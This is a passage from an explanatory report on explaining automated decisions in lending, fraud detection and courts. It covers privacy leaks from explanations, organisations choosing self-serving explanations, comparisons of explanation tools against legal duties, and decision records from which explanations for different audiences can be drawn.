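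The fear that explanations will help people evade a system is more reasonable when the system looks for fraud. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit card company that explains its fraud alerts by mentioning round amounts, such as $500. A fraudster who learns this can avoid an alert by stealing $487.20 instead. An honest cardholder can confirm that a payment was hers without knowing what triggered the alert. A benefits agency could likewise tell a claimant which documents would clear her claim without revealing what triggered the check. But she would then have no way to find out whether the trigger was discriminatory, so an auditor would have to check it.

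### Other people's data

An applicant's interest in a full explanation can also conflict with the interests of earlier borrowers, whose data trained the model. Prototype explanations are the most obvious case because they display those borrowers' records. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a direct breach of privacy to list the training records that most influenced a result.

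Counterfactuals can also expose people's private information. Some methods use the data of a real person who got the opposite decision, so that the example is realistic. Suppose a lender writes to a rejected applicant that it would have approved a 58-year-old vet in her postcode with an income of $94,000 and two credit cards. If she knows only one vet of that age nearby, she learns that vet's income. Martens and colleagues call this an explanation linkage attack because it links the explanation to something the recipient already knew.

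An explanation can reveal something about the training data even when it doesn't show any records. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's data tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested this with feature attributions on various datasets. Attributions based on backpropagation, which calculates how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input, leaked a significant amount of information about who was in the training data. This happens because they reveal where the decision boundary lies around a case, which can differ for cases the model was trained on. The 2025 privacy review identifies overfitting, where a model fits its training cases too closely, as a main cause of such leaks.

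Revealing that someone was in the training data for a general loan model is often harmless. But if a lender trained a model only on customers who had asked for help with unmanageable debts, anyone who could confirm that a neighbour was in the data would learn that the neighbour had asked for this help, which the neighbour probably wanted to keep private.

An explanation can also expose the person who receives it. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes attacks that infer someone's race or gender from the explanation of their case, or reconstruct their private inputs from Shapley values, the numbers that SHAP estimates. A lender should therefore treat an attribution as confidential even after removing the applicant's data from it.

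*DeepLeak* also notes that researchers have used differential privacy to reduce these risks. This technique adds random noise so that no single person's record has much effect on what comes out. Formally, take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible outputs S. The method M must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.1, including someone's record can make a given output at most about 10.5% more likely, so anyone who sees that output learns very little about whether the person was in the data. A smaller ε protects people better but requires more noise, which lowers the explanation's fidelity. With enough noise, an attribution could rank the wrong reason first.

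Much of what a refused applicant needs is her own data, which the lender can give her exactly. The lender can also use invented cases in place of real ones, as IBM's software did when it produced applicant 1272's list of changes. The conflict is harder to avoid if an applicant suspects discrimination, because she then needs to know how the lender treated people like her. Group totals may be enough to show a pattern without identifying anyone. If they aren't, someone with a duty of confidentiality has to look at the records on her behalf.

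### Choosing among defensible explanations

An organisation can satisfy a duty to explain with a true explanation that serves its own interests. Weller warned that it could pick one faithful explanation out of many. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) turned this warning into a general objection to explaining complicated models after the fact in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*.

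An explanation can be given in a cooperative or an adversarial context. A developer debugging her own model wants the most informative explanation she can get, so having several to choose from helps her. A bank that has refused a customer knows that she may use the explanation against it. The bank also has little to lose by giving her a poor explanation, because she may never come back. People who deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to be truthful, because a false explanation damages trust in their later dealings.

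The bank can choose among many explanations for the same decision. In a standard German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. The choice of model also affects the explanation. When they generated counterfactuals for a typical individual from one model of these data, fewer than half also worked for a second model that had reached the same decision. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions but could have quite different SHAP attributions even where they agreed. Attributions can also look convincing when there is no real relationship to explain. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same model trained on random labels.

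Another choice is the reference group with which SHAP compares the applicant. For a simple linear model, SHAP's attribution for each input is the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. Suppose a score rises one point for every $1,000 of income and falls one point for every $1,000 of debt. An applicant earns $40,000, owes $30,000 and wants a loan to combine her debts.

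| Reference group | Average income | Average debt | Points for income | Points for debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $50,000 | $10,000 | −10 | −20 |
| Applicants for the same type of loan | $55,000 | $30,000 | −15 | 0 |

The loan applicant's main problem is debt when the lender compares her with all applicants. When it compares her with people who want the same type of loan, her main problem is income, and debt has no effect. Both calculations are correct, and the lender could defend either group as the natural comparison, so nobody could show that it had given her the wrong reason. Martens and colleagues also warn that explanations can be made to hide bias.

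Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the organisation's explanations and test the decisions directly. That is sound advice for a regulator, but a refused applicant usually can't query the system. To protect applicants, a regulator could specify the explanation method, its settings and the reference group before any dispute arises, so that the lender couldn't choose them after seeing the result. The lender could still choose between models of similar accuracy. Bordt and colleagues expect models that people can read directly to leave less room for manipulation, though they knew of no research testing this between parties with opposed interests.

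Their argument applies to the question of which inputs mattered most, which may have no single correct answer for a complicated model. It doesn't apply to the debt recorded in the applicant's file, the cut-off, or whether a clerk overrode the score. Statements about these are true or false whichever method the lender prefers, so they are the most useful parts of an explanation for an applicant to insist on.

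An experiment from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin shows what an organisation can gain by explaining itself. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked (a process explanation), another learned how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales:

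| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

Both kinds of explanation significantly increased trust. The researchers attribute this to people's sense that the procedure was fair. Feeling respected was the strongest factor, accounting for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

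These are large effects, although participants only imagined losing a case and said what they would do. Even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal stayed above the midpoint of the scale. No group received an empty explanation like the one at the photocopier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of receiving any reason at all, though the importance of respect suggests that being given a reason matters a lot in itself.

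The researchers present higher trust and fewer appeals as a benefit for courts, and they are a benefit if the rulings are right. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 unfavourable rulings are wrong, and half of all losing parties appeal. If explanations reduce that share to 40% for right and wrong rulings alike, the courts avoid 450 − 360 = 90 unnecessary appeals, but 10 more people accept a wrong ruling. An explanation that also served the losing parties would discourage appeals against right rulings and encourage appeals against wrong ones. To test whether an explanation does this, researchers would have to include some rulings with mistakes that people have a fair chance of spotting from the explanation.

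## Whether one explanation can serve everyone

Even a lender that has nothing to hide and wants to help everyone who asks about its decisions might need more than one explanation, because the facts that answer one party's question may not answer another's.

### Three rules and one letter

Two hundred people apply for a loan, 100 of them immigrants and 100 born in the country. In each group, 60 people earn at least $30,000. Of those 60 immigrants, 30 live in postcode P. None of the 60 native-born applicants do. The lender might use any of three rules:

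- Rule A approves everyone who earns $30,000 or more.
- Rule B does the same but refuses everyone in postcode P.
- Rule C ignores income and approves everyone who owes $10,000 or less, which happens to be 60 people in each group.

One applicant lives in postcode Q, earns $26,000 and owes $14,000. All three rules refuse her.

| Rule | Immigrants approved | Native-born approved | Her letter |
|---|---|---|---|
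| A | 60 | 60 | Income too low; $30,000 would have been enough |
| B | 30 | 60 | Income too low; $30,000 would have been enough |
| C | 60 | 60 | Debts too high; $10,000 would have been low enough |

Her letter is the same under rules A and B, and true under both. But rule B halves the immigrants' approval rate, which lowers the adverse impact ratio from 1 to 0.5. The approval rates therefore can't be worked out from her letter, because two rules with different rates produce the same letter.

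The approval rates can't replace the letter either. They are identical under rules A and C, so she can't tell from them whether to earn more or pay off her debts.

Under rule B, 30 immigrants who earn enough would learn from their letters that the lender refused them because of their postcode. The applicant in postcode Q has only her own letter, but an auditor who had all 110 refusal letters would find the postcode rule. The auditor would still need to know which applicants were immigrants to measure the rule's effect.

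Anyone with the lender's full rule can answer both questions. They can work out what the letter should say from one applicant's details, and each group's approval rate from everyone's details and group membership. But the lender may want to keep the rule from competitors or fraudsters, and the rule may be too complicated to read.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) argues formally that a simple explanation of a complex model must contain some error. It concludes that when a model is too complex for people to grasp, regulators can't enforce a demand for explanations that are both readable and highly faithful.

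Some decision rules are too complex to describe exactly on one page, whatever the wording. A rule with 15 yes-or-no inputs covers 2¹⁵, or 32,768, kinds of applicant. It can approve or refuse each kind, so an exact description of an arbitrary rule takes 32,768 bits. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, holds 24,000 bits. Real lending models are more regular than arbitrary rules, and rule A takes one line, but a model with hundreds of inputs may have no short, exact description.

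### One set of tools for three legal duties

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same explanation software could help US lenders with three duties. Under the rules in 2023, lenders had to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision and check whether a model disadvantaged protected groups. Banks also had to manage the risk that the model would stop working when conditions changed. The nonprofit research group FinRegLab ran the study with the Stanford economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, who also worked on *Unpacking the Black Box*.

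Seven companies supplied tools: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers added free ones, including SHAP and LIME. The tools had to explain four models that predicted credit card defaults from credit bureau records. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs each. A larger neural network and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, used 652.

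To meet the duty to give reasons, most of the companies named the four inputs that had counted most against each of 3,000 refused applicants. The researchers tested the fidelity of these reasons in two ways. First, they looked for other people with similar values for those four inputs. If the model approved many of them, something else must have mattered too. Second, they improved the applicant's values for the four inputs and checked whether the model then approved the applicant.

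| Test | Models | SHAP, strongest inputs towards refusal | LIME | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes approved (lower is better) | Complex | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Lookalikes approved (lower is better) | Logistic regression | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Applicants approved after improvement (higher is better) | Complex | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Applicants approved after improvement (higher is better) | Logistic regression | 9% | 16% | 2% |

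SHAP was clearly better for the complex models, but LIME was better at finding inputs that changed the logistic regression's decisions. Small choices in how a tool was used also mattered. Some SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect, whether it helped or hurt the applicant, so they could list a point in her favour as a reason for refusing her. These tools did worse on the complex models than the SHAP tools in the table.

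The companies also had to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, their suggestions worked for an average of 80% of applicants and involved eight changes. For the larger neural network, they worked for only 27%, even with an average of 137 changes. The most successful tool got 73% of applicants approved by that network, but it needed 538 changes per person, which hardly anyone could make. Many of the refused applicants were far from the cut-off, which made the task harder than it would be for near misses.

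For about 35% of applicants, the changes suggested for getting approved involved none of the four inputs given as reasons for refusal. Blattner and colleagues didn't check whether the suggested inputs were closely related to the ones given as reasons, so the real mismatch may be smaller. Still, even one applicant may need more than one explanation if she wants to know both why the lender refused her and what to do next.

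Checking for discrimination requires another list. The tools had to identify the ten inputs that contributed most to the gap between Black or Hispanic applicants and non-Hispanic white applicants. The better tools combined an input's importance to the model with its correlation with group membership.

Suppose a linear model subtracts one point for every $1,000 of debt and adds two for every year at the same address. An applicant who owes $20,000 more than average loses 20 points, so debt comes first in her letter. But if two groups of applicants owe the same on average, debt contributes nothing to the gap between their average scores. If one group has spent three fewer years at the same address on average, time at an address contributes six points to the gap, even though it may not have hurt this applicant.

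A list of these inputs did little to help close the gap. When the researchers followed advice to drop a few of them, fairness hardly improved and the predictions got significantly worse. Automated searches did better, for example by training a model to reduce both prediction errors and the gap between groups. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview of the project, notes that the most powerful approaches didn't necessarily start by explaining the model. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender could have used a fairer model may therefore learn more from the alternatives the lender tried than from an explanation of the model it chose.

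One list did serve two purposes in the tests on changing conditions. The tools first listed the ten inputs that mattered most to a model overall, and were then used to try to explain why it behaved differently on data from another period. Methods designed to explain the change did best in one test, but overall they had no clear advantage over the general lists.

Blattner and colleagues concluded that no tool or approach was best across all three duties. But SHAP-based tools mostly did well at each, using the numbers in different ways: the largest contributions for one applicant, the differences between groups, or the averages across everyone. The study therefore gives stronger support for giving each party a different output than for using different software for each. It tested those outputs on models, not people. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide what some inputs were,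 so nobody could turn the lists of contributions into the reasons a real letter would give.

### Different requirements from different laws

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion from European and partly German law. They worked out what an explanation has to achieve in each of three fields of law and examined 17 properties it might need, such as fidelity, brevity and a form that people can store.

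| Field of law | Reader | Purpose | Recommended explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company law | Directors, with or without expertise in the subject | Check that an output is plausible before relying on it | Feature attribution or similar |
| Data protection | Affected person | Understand the decision and object to it | Counterfactual and feature attribution |
| Product safety and liability | Machine learning experts | Find defects in the model | Global explanation, or a model people can read directly |

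The company law requirement comes from a 2011 German ruling, ISION, on directors who rely on outside experts. The expert must be independent and qualified, and the directors must provide all the necessary information and check the advice carefully for plausibility. Directors who fail to do this can be liable for the company's losses. Some legal scholars think a director can check a model's output without an explanation, by comparing it with market knowledge and experience. Fresz and colleagues disagree, because a plausibility check means looking for wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions in the advice itself.

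A property that one reader needs in an explanation can be unnecessary or even harmful for another. If an explanation method gives a different answer each time, a director or an applicant won't know which to believe. Consistency matters less to an engineer, who can run the method 50 times and needs only one run to expose a fault. The engineer may also want to see the training records behind an output, but the lender shouldn't show those records to an applicant.

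All three fields require fidelity, which current methods rarely guarantee. Fresz and colleagues suggest using several methods and checking whether they agree, though they accept that agreement isn't proof. Tests by Blattner and colleagues give this some support. On the complex models, pairs of the best SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons, while pairs of the less accurate LIME tools shared only 0.3. But the best tools all used SHAP, so they may have agreed because they share a method, and they could share its mistakes.

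The legal analysis is slightly out of date. Fresz and colleagues doubted that a counterfactual alone would satisfy the GDPR, but the following year the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case that it might. Product liability also fits lending poorly, because it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data but not a refused loan. The contrast between directors and applicants is more useful here, because both could ask about the same credit model.

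### What a combined score hides

An organisation might accept these differences and still look for the best compromise. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, score five explanation methods for a bank's fraud detection system, using a typical system profile and not a particular bank. They rate each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties and combine the ratings into three scores:

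- compliance = 0.6 × auditability + 0.4 × traceability;
- users = 0.6 × comprehensibility + 0.4 × actionability;
- developers = 0.5 × fidelity + 0.4 × usefulness for debugging + 0.1 × efficiency.

Because the system can block payments without waiting for a person, the compliance scores rise by 15% and the user scores by 10%, up to a maximum of 5. The resulting weights are 0.4 each for compliance and users, and 0.2 for developers.

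| Method | Compliance | Users | Developers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules extracted from the model | 5.00 | 2.86 | 3.80 | 3.90 |
| SHAP | 3.91 | 3.30 | 4.70 | 3.82 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.76 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3.80 |
| LIME | 2.76 | 4.40 | 3.50 | 3.56 |
| Prototypes | 2.30 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.52 |

The methods' compliance scores run from 2.30 to 5.00, even though their totals are close. SHAP and counterfactuals differ by only 0.02 in total, although one is much better for compliance and the other for users. In the total, a high score for one party offsets a low score for another, but the method still serves the second party poorly. Mestre and colleagues count 3.5 or more as high, and no method reaches that for all three parties.

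The ranking is also fragile because it depends on a judgement about whose needs matter more. Extracted rules come first when compliance and users are each weighted 0.4. With the same ratings but weights of 0.3 for compliance and 0.5 for users, extracted rules come last with 3.69 and counterfactuals come first with 4.03.

Fidelity counts only towards the developers' score, so it makes up a tenth of the total. If the fidelity rating for counterfactuals fell from 4 to 1, their total would drop by 0.3 and their user score would still be a perfect 5.00. A customer could receive an explanation that is clear and practical but false. Such an explanation would fail the legal requirements in all three fields that Fresz and colleagues studied.

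The single user score also covers both fraud analysts and the customer service agents who explain blocked payments to cardholders. Mestre and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they based the ratings on the literature and expert judgement, without user studies. LIME's user score of 4.40 looks too high given the retailer's fraud experiments, where LIME made analysts more certain but no better at their work.

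They recommend running SHAP on every payment, producing counterfactuals for blocked payments that customers dispute or analysts review, and extracting rules once a week for auditors. This is sensible and doesn't depend on one method being best overall. The separate scores support it much better than the total does. However, their sample counterfactual would give a thief too much information, because it reveals that the bank would have allowed a payment under £120 in the cardholder's home country.

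### When a simple published rule is enough

A lender could avoid much of this by using a rule that everyone can read. Fresz and colleagues describe a directly readable model as a complete explanation of itself, provided it is small enough to understand. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) predicted that the explanations organisations need for safety certification would become more like those that protect people's rights, so that some would serve both purposes.

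If the lender publishes Rule A, each party can combine it with other information to answer most of their questions.

| Party | What they can work out from rule A | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Whether she qualifies, and by how much she falls short | The income the lender recorded for her |
| Clerk | Whether the output follows from the file | Authority and grounds to make an exception |
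| Developer | Whether the software applies the rule correctly | Records of who repaid |
| Auditor | Whom the lender should have approved | Everybody's data, groups and actual decisions |
| Court | Whether the rule is lawful | Evidence that the lender applied it in this case |

One explanation can serve everyone when the rule is short and uses facts that applicants can check. The two-clause rule for applicant 1272 is short enough, but it depends mostly on a risk estimate that somebody else calculated. If the lender published the rule, the applicant would be left asking why the estimate was 65.

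The published rule must also be the one that decides the case. Schufa's new score doesn't meet this condition if a mortgage lender uses the separate score instead. The rule must also be reasonably safe to publish, as an income threshold is when the lender checks income against payslips, but a bank's fraud rules are not.

Even then, the rule has to predict well enough. On FICO's data, a readable model predicted repayment about as well as the best neural network. The results of Blattner and colleagues were less favourable to simple models. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the logistic regression ranked the defaulter as riskier 82% of the time, compared with 87% for XGBoost. Most of the simple models also had larger gaps between groups.

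The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the researchers tuned the complex models more thoroughly. The logistic regression wasn't very simple either, since few applicants could make use of 44 weighted inputs. But a simple model can still disadvantage the people it is meant to help. A reliable borrower might well prefer getting a loan from a model she can't understand to being refused one with a clear explanation.

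The trade-off disappears when a decision requires no prediction. If the law entitles everyone with an income below a certain limit to a benefit, the agency can decide who is eligible without predicting who will repay or commit fraud. A more complicated model would not make those decisions more accurate, and the agency can publish the rule in full.

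## Drawing several explanations from one decision record

When a lender's rule is too complicated or too sensitive to publish, the parties can still share a record of each decision. Each party then gets its own explanation, drawn from the same stored facts. A half-page letter to the applicant and a court file of several boxes should both give the same debts, score and cut-off.

### What the record must hold

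The applicant scored 612 against a cut-off of 620 because her file listed debts of $9,000 when she owed $4,000. The lender would need to store roughly the following about her refusal.

| Stored in the record | Applicant's letter | Operator's screen | Audit table | Court file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with source and date | Her own figures, such as debts of $9,000 | The same figures | The same figures, without her name | Everything as it stood in March |
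| Calculated values | Debt-to-income ratio | Ratio | Ratio | Ratio and formula |
| Model version and settings | Reference number | Version and known weaknesses | Version | Working copy of the model |
| Score and cut-off | 612 and 620 | Both, with the score's uncertainty | Both | Both, with who set the cut-off and why |
| Contribution of each input | Main reasons in words | Largest contributions | Averages by group | All the numbers and the method |
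| Human steps and reasons | Whether a person reviewed the case, and why they refused it | Colleagues' earlier notes | Whether staff overrode the score | Names, times and original notes |
| Group membership, kept separately | – | – | Needed to compare groups | Only if she alleges discrimination |
| Explanations already sent | The letter | Copy | Date and type | Exact copies |

The audit table has one row for each of thousands of records, so the lender has to store approvals in the same format as refusals.

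The ICO's advice covers several of these rows. *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2022) reports that the ICO recommends recording the key decision points, how the organisation verified the result, the business rules it applied, and why it rejected any alternatives.

The record should also include the reasons for the cut-off, even though they aren't specific to this applicant. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that the form of an explanation should depend on who is justifying what to whom. They consider an institution accountable when it must justify to someone with real powers of oversight how it developed and used its decision procedure. A regulator who asks why the cut-off is 620 needs the minutes of the meeting where it was set.

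### Layers built on an impact assessment

Some of this material should already exist, because the GDPR requires organisations to write a data protection impact assessment before they process personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2020) consider the usual focus on an individual right to explanation too narrow, and want organisations to use the assessment to produce "multi-layered explanations" of their systems.

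An earlier version of the argument, *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR*, lists layers of explanation such as general information about the algorithm, explanations for groups and legal justification. A lender could tell everyone what its model predicts and from which data, tell self-employed applicants how the model treats irregular income, and give the regulator its legal grounds for using that data. The process is meant to be circular, so repeated complaints about outdated debts, for example, should lead the lender to revisit its assessment.

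The proposal puts the general layers in the assessment and makes somebody responsible for writing them. But a lender writes its assessment before the system goes into use, so it can't contain this applicant's score or her wrong debt figure. The lender still needs a record of the decision about her, linked to the version of the assessment in force at the time. She also needs somewhere to take her complaint. Mike (2026) concludes that explainable AI is legally necessary for contesting decisions under the GDPR, but insufficient without genuine human oversight, rights to challenge and impact assessments.

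### Sentences from an audit trail

Researchers, mainly from King's College London and the University of Southampton, have built software that writes explanations from records of individual decisions. *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020) describes the three-month project with the ICO that began this work. A decision's provenance is the data, people, organisations and steps that led to it.

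The imaginary lender automatically rejects applications with a predicted risk of non-repayment above 50%, and approves those with a risk of 20% or less. It sends the rest to a loan officer. The software stores each item of data, step and responsible party as a point in a network, with links between them. For application 48, the network starts with a request for $35,000 over 60 months, a credit history from one outside agency and a credit score from another. These lead to the model's inputs, then to a predicted risk of 35.4% and a recommendation to approve, then to a review by officer 112, and then to a refusal.

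To answer a question, the software runs a query that finds the relevant part of the network, then uses the results to fill the gaps in a prewritten sentence. The researchers and the ICO identified 13 types of explanation and built eight. They left out the three about fairness and bias because those terms have no agreed definitions, and the two about the lender's wider procedures and monitoring because those depend on human work outside the software. The absence of those five would probably matter most to an auditor.

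Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, turned this into a general method:

1. A legal or business expert lists the explanations required, with the minimum content and a sample sentence for each.
2. An engineer works out which data, steps and people the system must log to support those sentences.
3. The engineer writes a query for each explanation, such as "find every credit record that contributed to this decision".
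4. The engineer turns the sample sentence into a grammatical plan with gaps for the results.
5. A profile for each audience adjusts the wording, so that "your credit score" in the applicant's version becomes "the borrower's credit score" in the bank's.

The method was tried on simulated decisions about credit cards and school places, using fictitious data. The school explanations took about two hours of work per sentence. At that rate, the 34 sentences for credit cards would take about nine working days, not counting legal analysis or connecting the software to a real lender's systems. Eight staff from a credit reference agency and four from a school admissions team gave overwhelmingly positive feedback, but no applicants or parents took part.

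A profile changes only the wording. What each audience learns depends heavily on the list of required explanations, as the samples that Tsakalakis and colleagues drew up for refused loan 437 show.

| | Applicant's version | Bank staff's version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Negative credit history | Score below 750 |
| Score | – | 715 |
| Payments | Three late | Two late, one missed |
| Alternative | – | A loan of up to £10,000, rejected because the amount fell outside a 20% limit |
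| Date of the credit score | – | 3 October 2020 |
| Staff review | How to request one | Completed on 18 February 2021 |

The applicant doesn't learn that she was 35 points short, that the bank had considered a different loan, or that her credit score was more than four months old when an officer reviewed the decision. None of this is hard to understand, so her being a layperson doesn't explain why it was left out. Tsakalakis and colleagues acknowledge that the samples reflect a tension between applicants' needs and organisations' interests, and that their industry partners approved the samples. The researchers expect applicants to need more information, such as the weight of each factor, which their audit trail didn't capture.

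### A maintained record of the model's behaviour

The missing weights reflect a general weakness of this approach, which tracks the model's inputs and outputs but treats the model itself as a closed box. Müller and colleagues propose a "scientific theory of a black box" to explain the model itself. It has five components: a store of the model's inputs and outputs, a chosen type of readable rule, procedures for building and updating the rules, the current rules, and documentation that lets an outsider check and maintain everything.

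Unlike an ordinary surrogate, the rules must agree with the model on every stored case, so the software has to repair them if a new case breaks the agreement. In Müller and colleagues' version, each rule is a box that sets limits on up to three inputs. A lender's rule might be "refuse if the risk estimate is from 60 to 71 and the number of accounts is from 10 to 17". For each new case, LIME picks the inputs that mattered most, and the software looks for a box that uses those inputs. If the case falls outside every such box, the software stretches an existing one or adds another. If the case falls inside a box whose answer differs from the model's, the software breaks up that box and redistributes its cases.

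People then get explanations by querying the record through procedures the researchers call interfaces. One interface returns the box that contains a given case. Another finds the nearest box with a different answer, which gives a counterfactual. A third maps which inputs matter for which kinds of case. All three use the same cases and rules, so their answers are easier to reconcile than the output of three unrelated methods.

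The test used a neural network that sorts abalone, a type of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements. After 4,177 cases, 20 boxes reproduced all of the network's answers, and 187 cases (4.5%) had triggered an update. Some credit models use hundreds of inputs. If three inputs can't separate two cases with different answers, the software allows a fourth and rebuilds all the rules, so the boxes for a credit model could become too complicated to read. Müller and colleagues describe how developers, fish-farm staff, auditors and wholesalers might each use the record, but nobody from these groups tried it.

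Perfect agreement with past cases also doesn't show how the model works. As Müller and colleagues accept, two sets of rules can match every stored answer for different reasons. An applicant whom EU law entitles to "the procedure and principles actually applied" would get a rule that fits her result but may not be the procedure that produced it. Since updating the rules can dissolve a box, the lender would also have to save them as they stood when it wrote to her. Otherwise she could ask again a month later and get a different reason, even though the model hadn't changed.

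### The same evidence for three readers

Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, leave the wording of explanations to language models. For each case, their system, XstrAI, creates a fixed "ExplanationCard" with the prediction, the person's data, the SHAP attributions and a list of claims to avoid, such as medical advice. Three language-model agents then work from the card. One plans the explanation for a clinician, a patient or a data scientist, another writes it, and the third checks it against the card and can send it back for revision up to twice.

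In one stroke case, the checking agent caught a serious mistake in the draft for the patient, which listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had made that prediction less likely.

The researchers tested XstrAI on 208 cases from two public datasets on diabetes and stroke. Three other language models ranked its texts against those of 11 simpler set-ups. XstrAI came first for clinicians and patients and third for data scientists. To measure fidelity, the researchers had another language model identify from each text whether each factor had raised or lowered the prediction.

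| Text | Direction of factors preserved | Agreement with original order |
|---|---|---|
| XstrAI, clinician | 100% | 99% |
| XstrAI, data scientist | 100% | 99% |
| XstrAI, patient | 70% | 79% |
| Single prompt, patient (two models) | 99% | 89% and 96% |

The patient texts that the judges liked best were thus much less faithful than those from a single prompt that only described the reader. For some of the lost 30%, the text may have left a factor's direction vague rather than reversing it. XstrAI deliberately changes the order, putting factors patients can act on, such as weight, ahead of ones they can't, such as age. This helps with planning, but a reader who takes the first factor for the most important one will misunderstand the prediction. A refusal letter written this way could put credit card debt first when another factor had counted more.

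Fifteen people also rated XstrAI's texts, five for each audience. The clinicians and data scientists had at least three years' experience, but lay people stood in for patients. On a five-point scale, clinicians gave the texts 4.7 for being understandable and 4.1 for trust, while lay readers gave them 4.2 and 3.0. The ratings are weak evidence that the explanations worked, because the raters saw no competing texts, were not tested on what they had understood, and were not reading about their own health.

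### Conditions for success

For several explanations to serve as accounts of one decision, they have to meet four conditions:

- every version refers to the same model and the same moment;
- no version contradicts another;
- each version marks what it leaves out;
- someone independent can compare a version with the record.

IBM's tutorial doesn't meet the condition that all explanations describe the same model, because its data scientist and its customer get explanations of different models. To meet this condition, a lender has to put a version number and a date on every explanation as well as on every decision. In *X-SYS*, a general design for explanation software, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026) want auditors to be able to reconstruct which model, data and settings produced an explanation.

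Two versions of an explanation can't contradict each other if the decision record is consistent and each version contains only statements that follow from it. A lender with six versions therefore needs only six checks against the record, whereas comparing every pair would take 15.

Drawing several explanations from one record only works if words keep their meaning from one version to the next. For loan 437, payment record 70553 is a "late payment" in the applicant's version and a "missed payment" in the staff's. The difference matters because a missed payment may count for more, and an applicant who paid three weeks late could dispute the word "missed" if she saw it.

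The online demonstrator from Open Provenance contradicts itself more clearly, within the explanations for a single applicant. For one approved loan, six items, including job title, home ownership and number of bankruptcies, appear both in the list of data the lender considered and in the list of data it excluded. "Considered" probably covers everything that entered the software, while "excluded" covers columns dropped before the model ran. Even read this way, the "excluded" list may mislead, because the published record for application 48 shows that home ownership reached the model as a yes-or-no input called "rent". The software may have dropped the original column but kept the information.

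Some omissions are necessary, and a letter that listed every stored field would be unreadable. But readers can't ask for information they don't know exists. The letter for loan 437 could have ended with "We also considered a different loan amount. You can ask us why we did not offer it." A fraud team could say that it had withheld the reason a check was triggered and name the body that can inspect that reason.

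An independent checker would test a letter by finding the field in the record that supports each statement. Suppose the letter to the applicant with the wrong debts says that her score was 612, that her debts were the main reason, and that a member of staff reviewed the decision. The checker can confirm the score, rerun the stored model to test the reason, and look for the review in the log. If the log shows only that a clerk opened the file for four seconds, the statement about the review should be removed. The lender could also give an outsider a cryptographic hash of the record on the day of the decision. This is a short code calculated from the file, and it would no longer match if anyone changed the record later. It wouldn't show whether the debt figure was right in the first place.

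### Where the record falls short

Software can log what a person did more easily than why they did it. The record for application 48 lists the officer, the review policy and the four documents reviewed, but not why the officer refused an applicant whom the model had recommended for approval. The researchers had simulated the officer, so the refusal had no reason that could be recorded. A real lender using the same fields would also have no record of why its staff overrode the model.

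A ready-made sentence can hide this gap. The sample explanation for another application states that the officer's decision "was based on" the application, the recommendation, the credit history and the credit score. The same sentence for application 48 would imply that the officer refused the loan partly because of a recommendation to approve it. A lender can make staff enter a reason before they depart from the model, though busy staff may enter only "policy". Huynh and colleagues also concede that they don't know how to tell from such a record whether a person's involvement was meaningful.

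The record also usually covers only the lender's part of the decision. It can show that a credit agency supplied a score of 702, but the agency holds the late-payment data and the formula that produced the score. Even if the lender stored the agency's reference number for each score and the agency kept a matching record, an applicant might have to question two companies, and each could blame the other for any error.

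A complete record is also a detailed file on somebody who may never become a customer. Data protection law limits how long a lender may keep it, but deleting it early can destroy evidence the applicant needs for a complaint. One reasonable compromise is to keep the full record, with access restricted by role, until the deadline for legal claims has passed, and then keep only anonymous totals. The store of cases that Müller and colleagues propose makes this compromise harder. If a former applicant's case set the limits of a box, deleting that case removes the evidence for the rule. They leave questions of access and retention to whoever runs the system.

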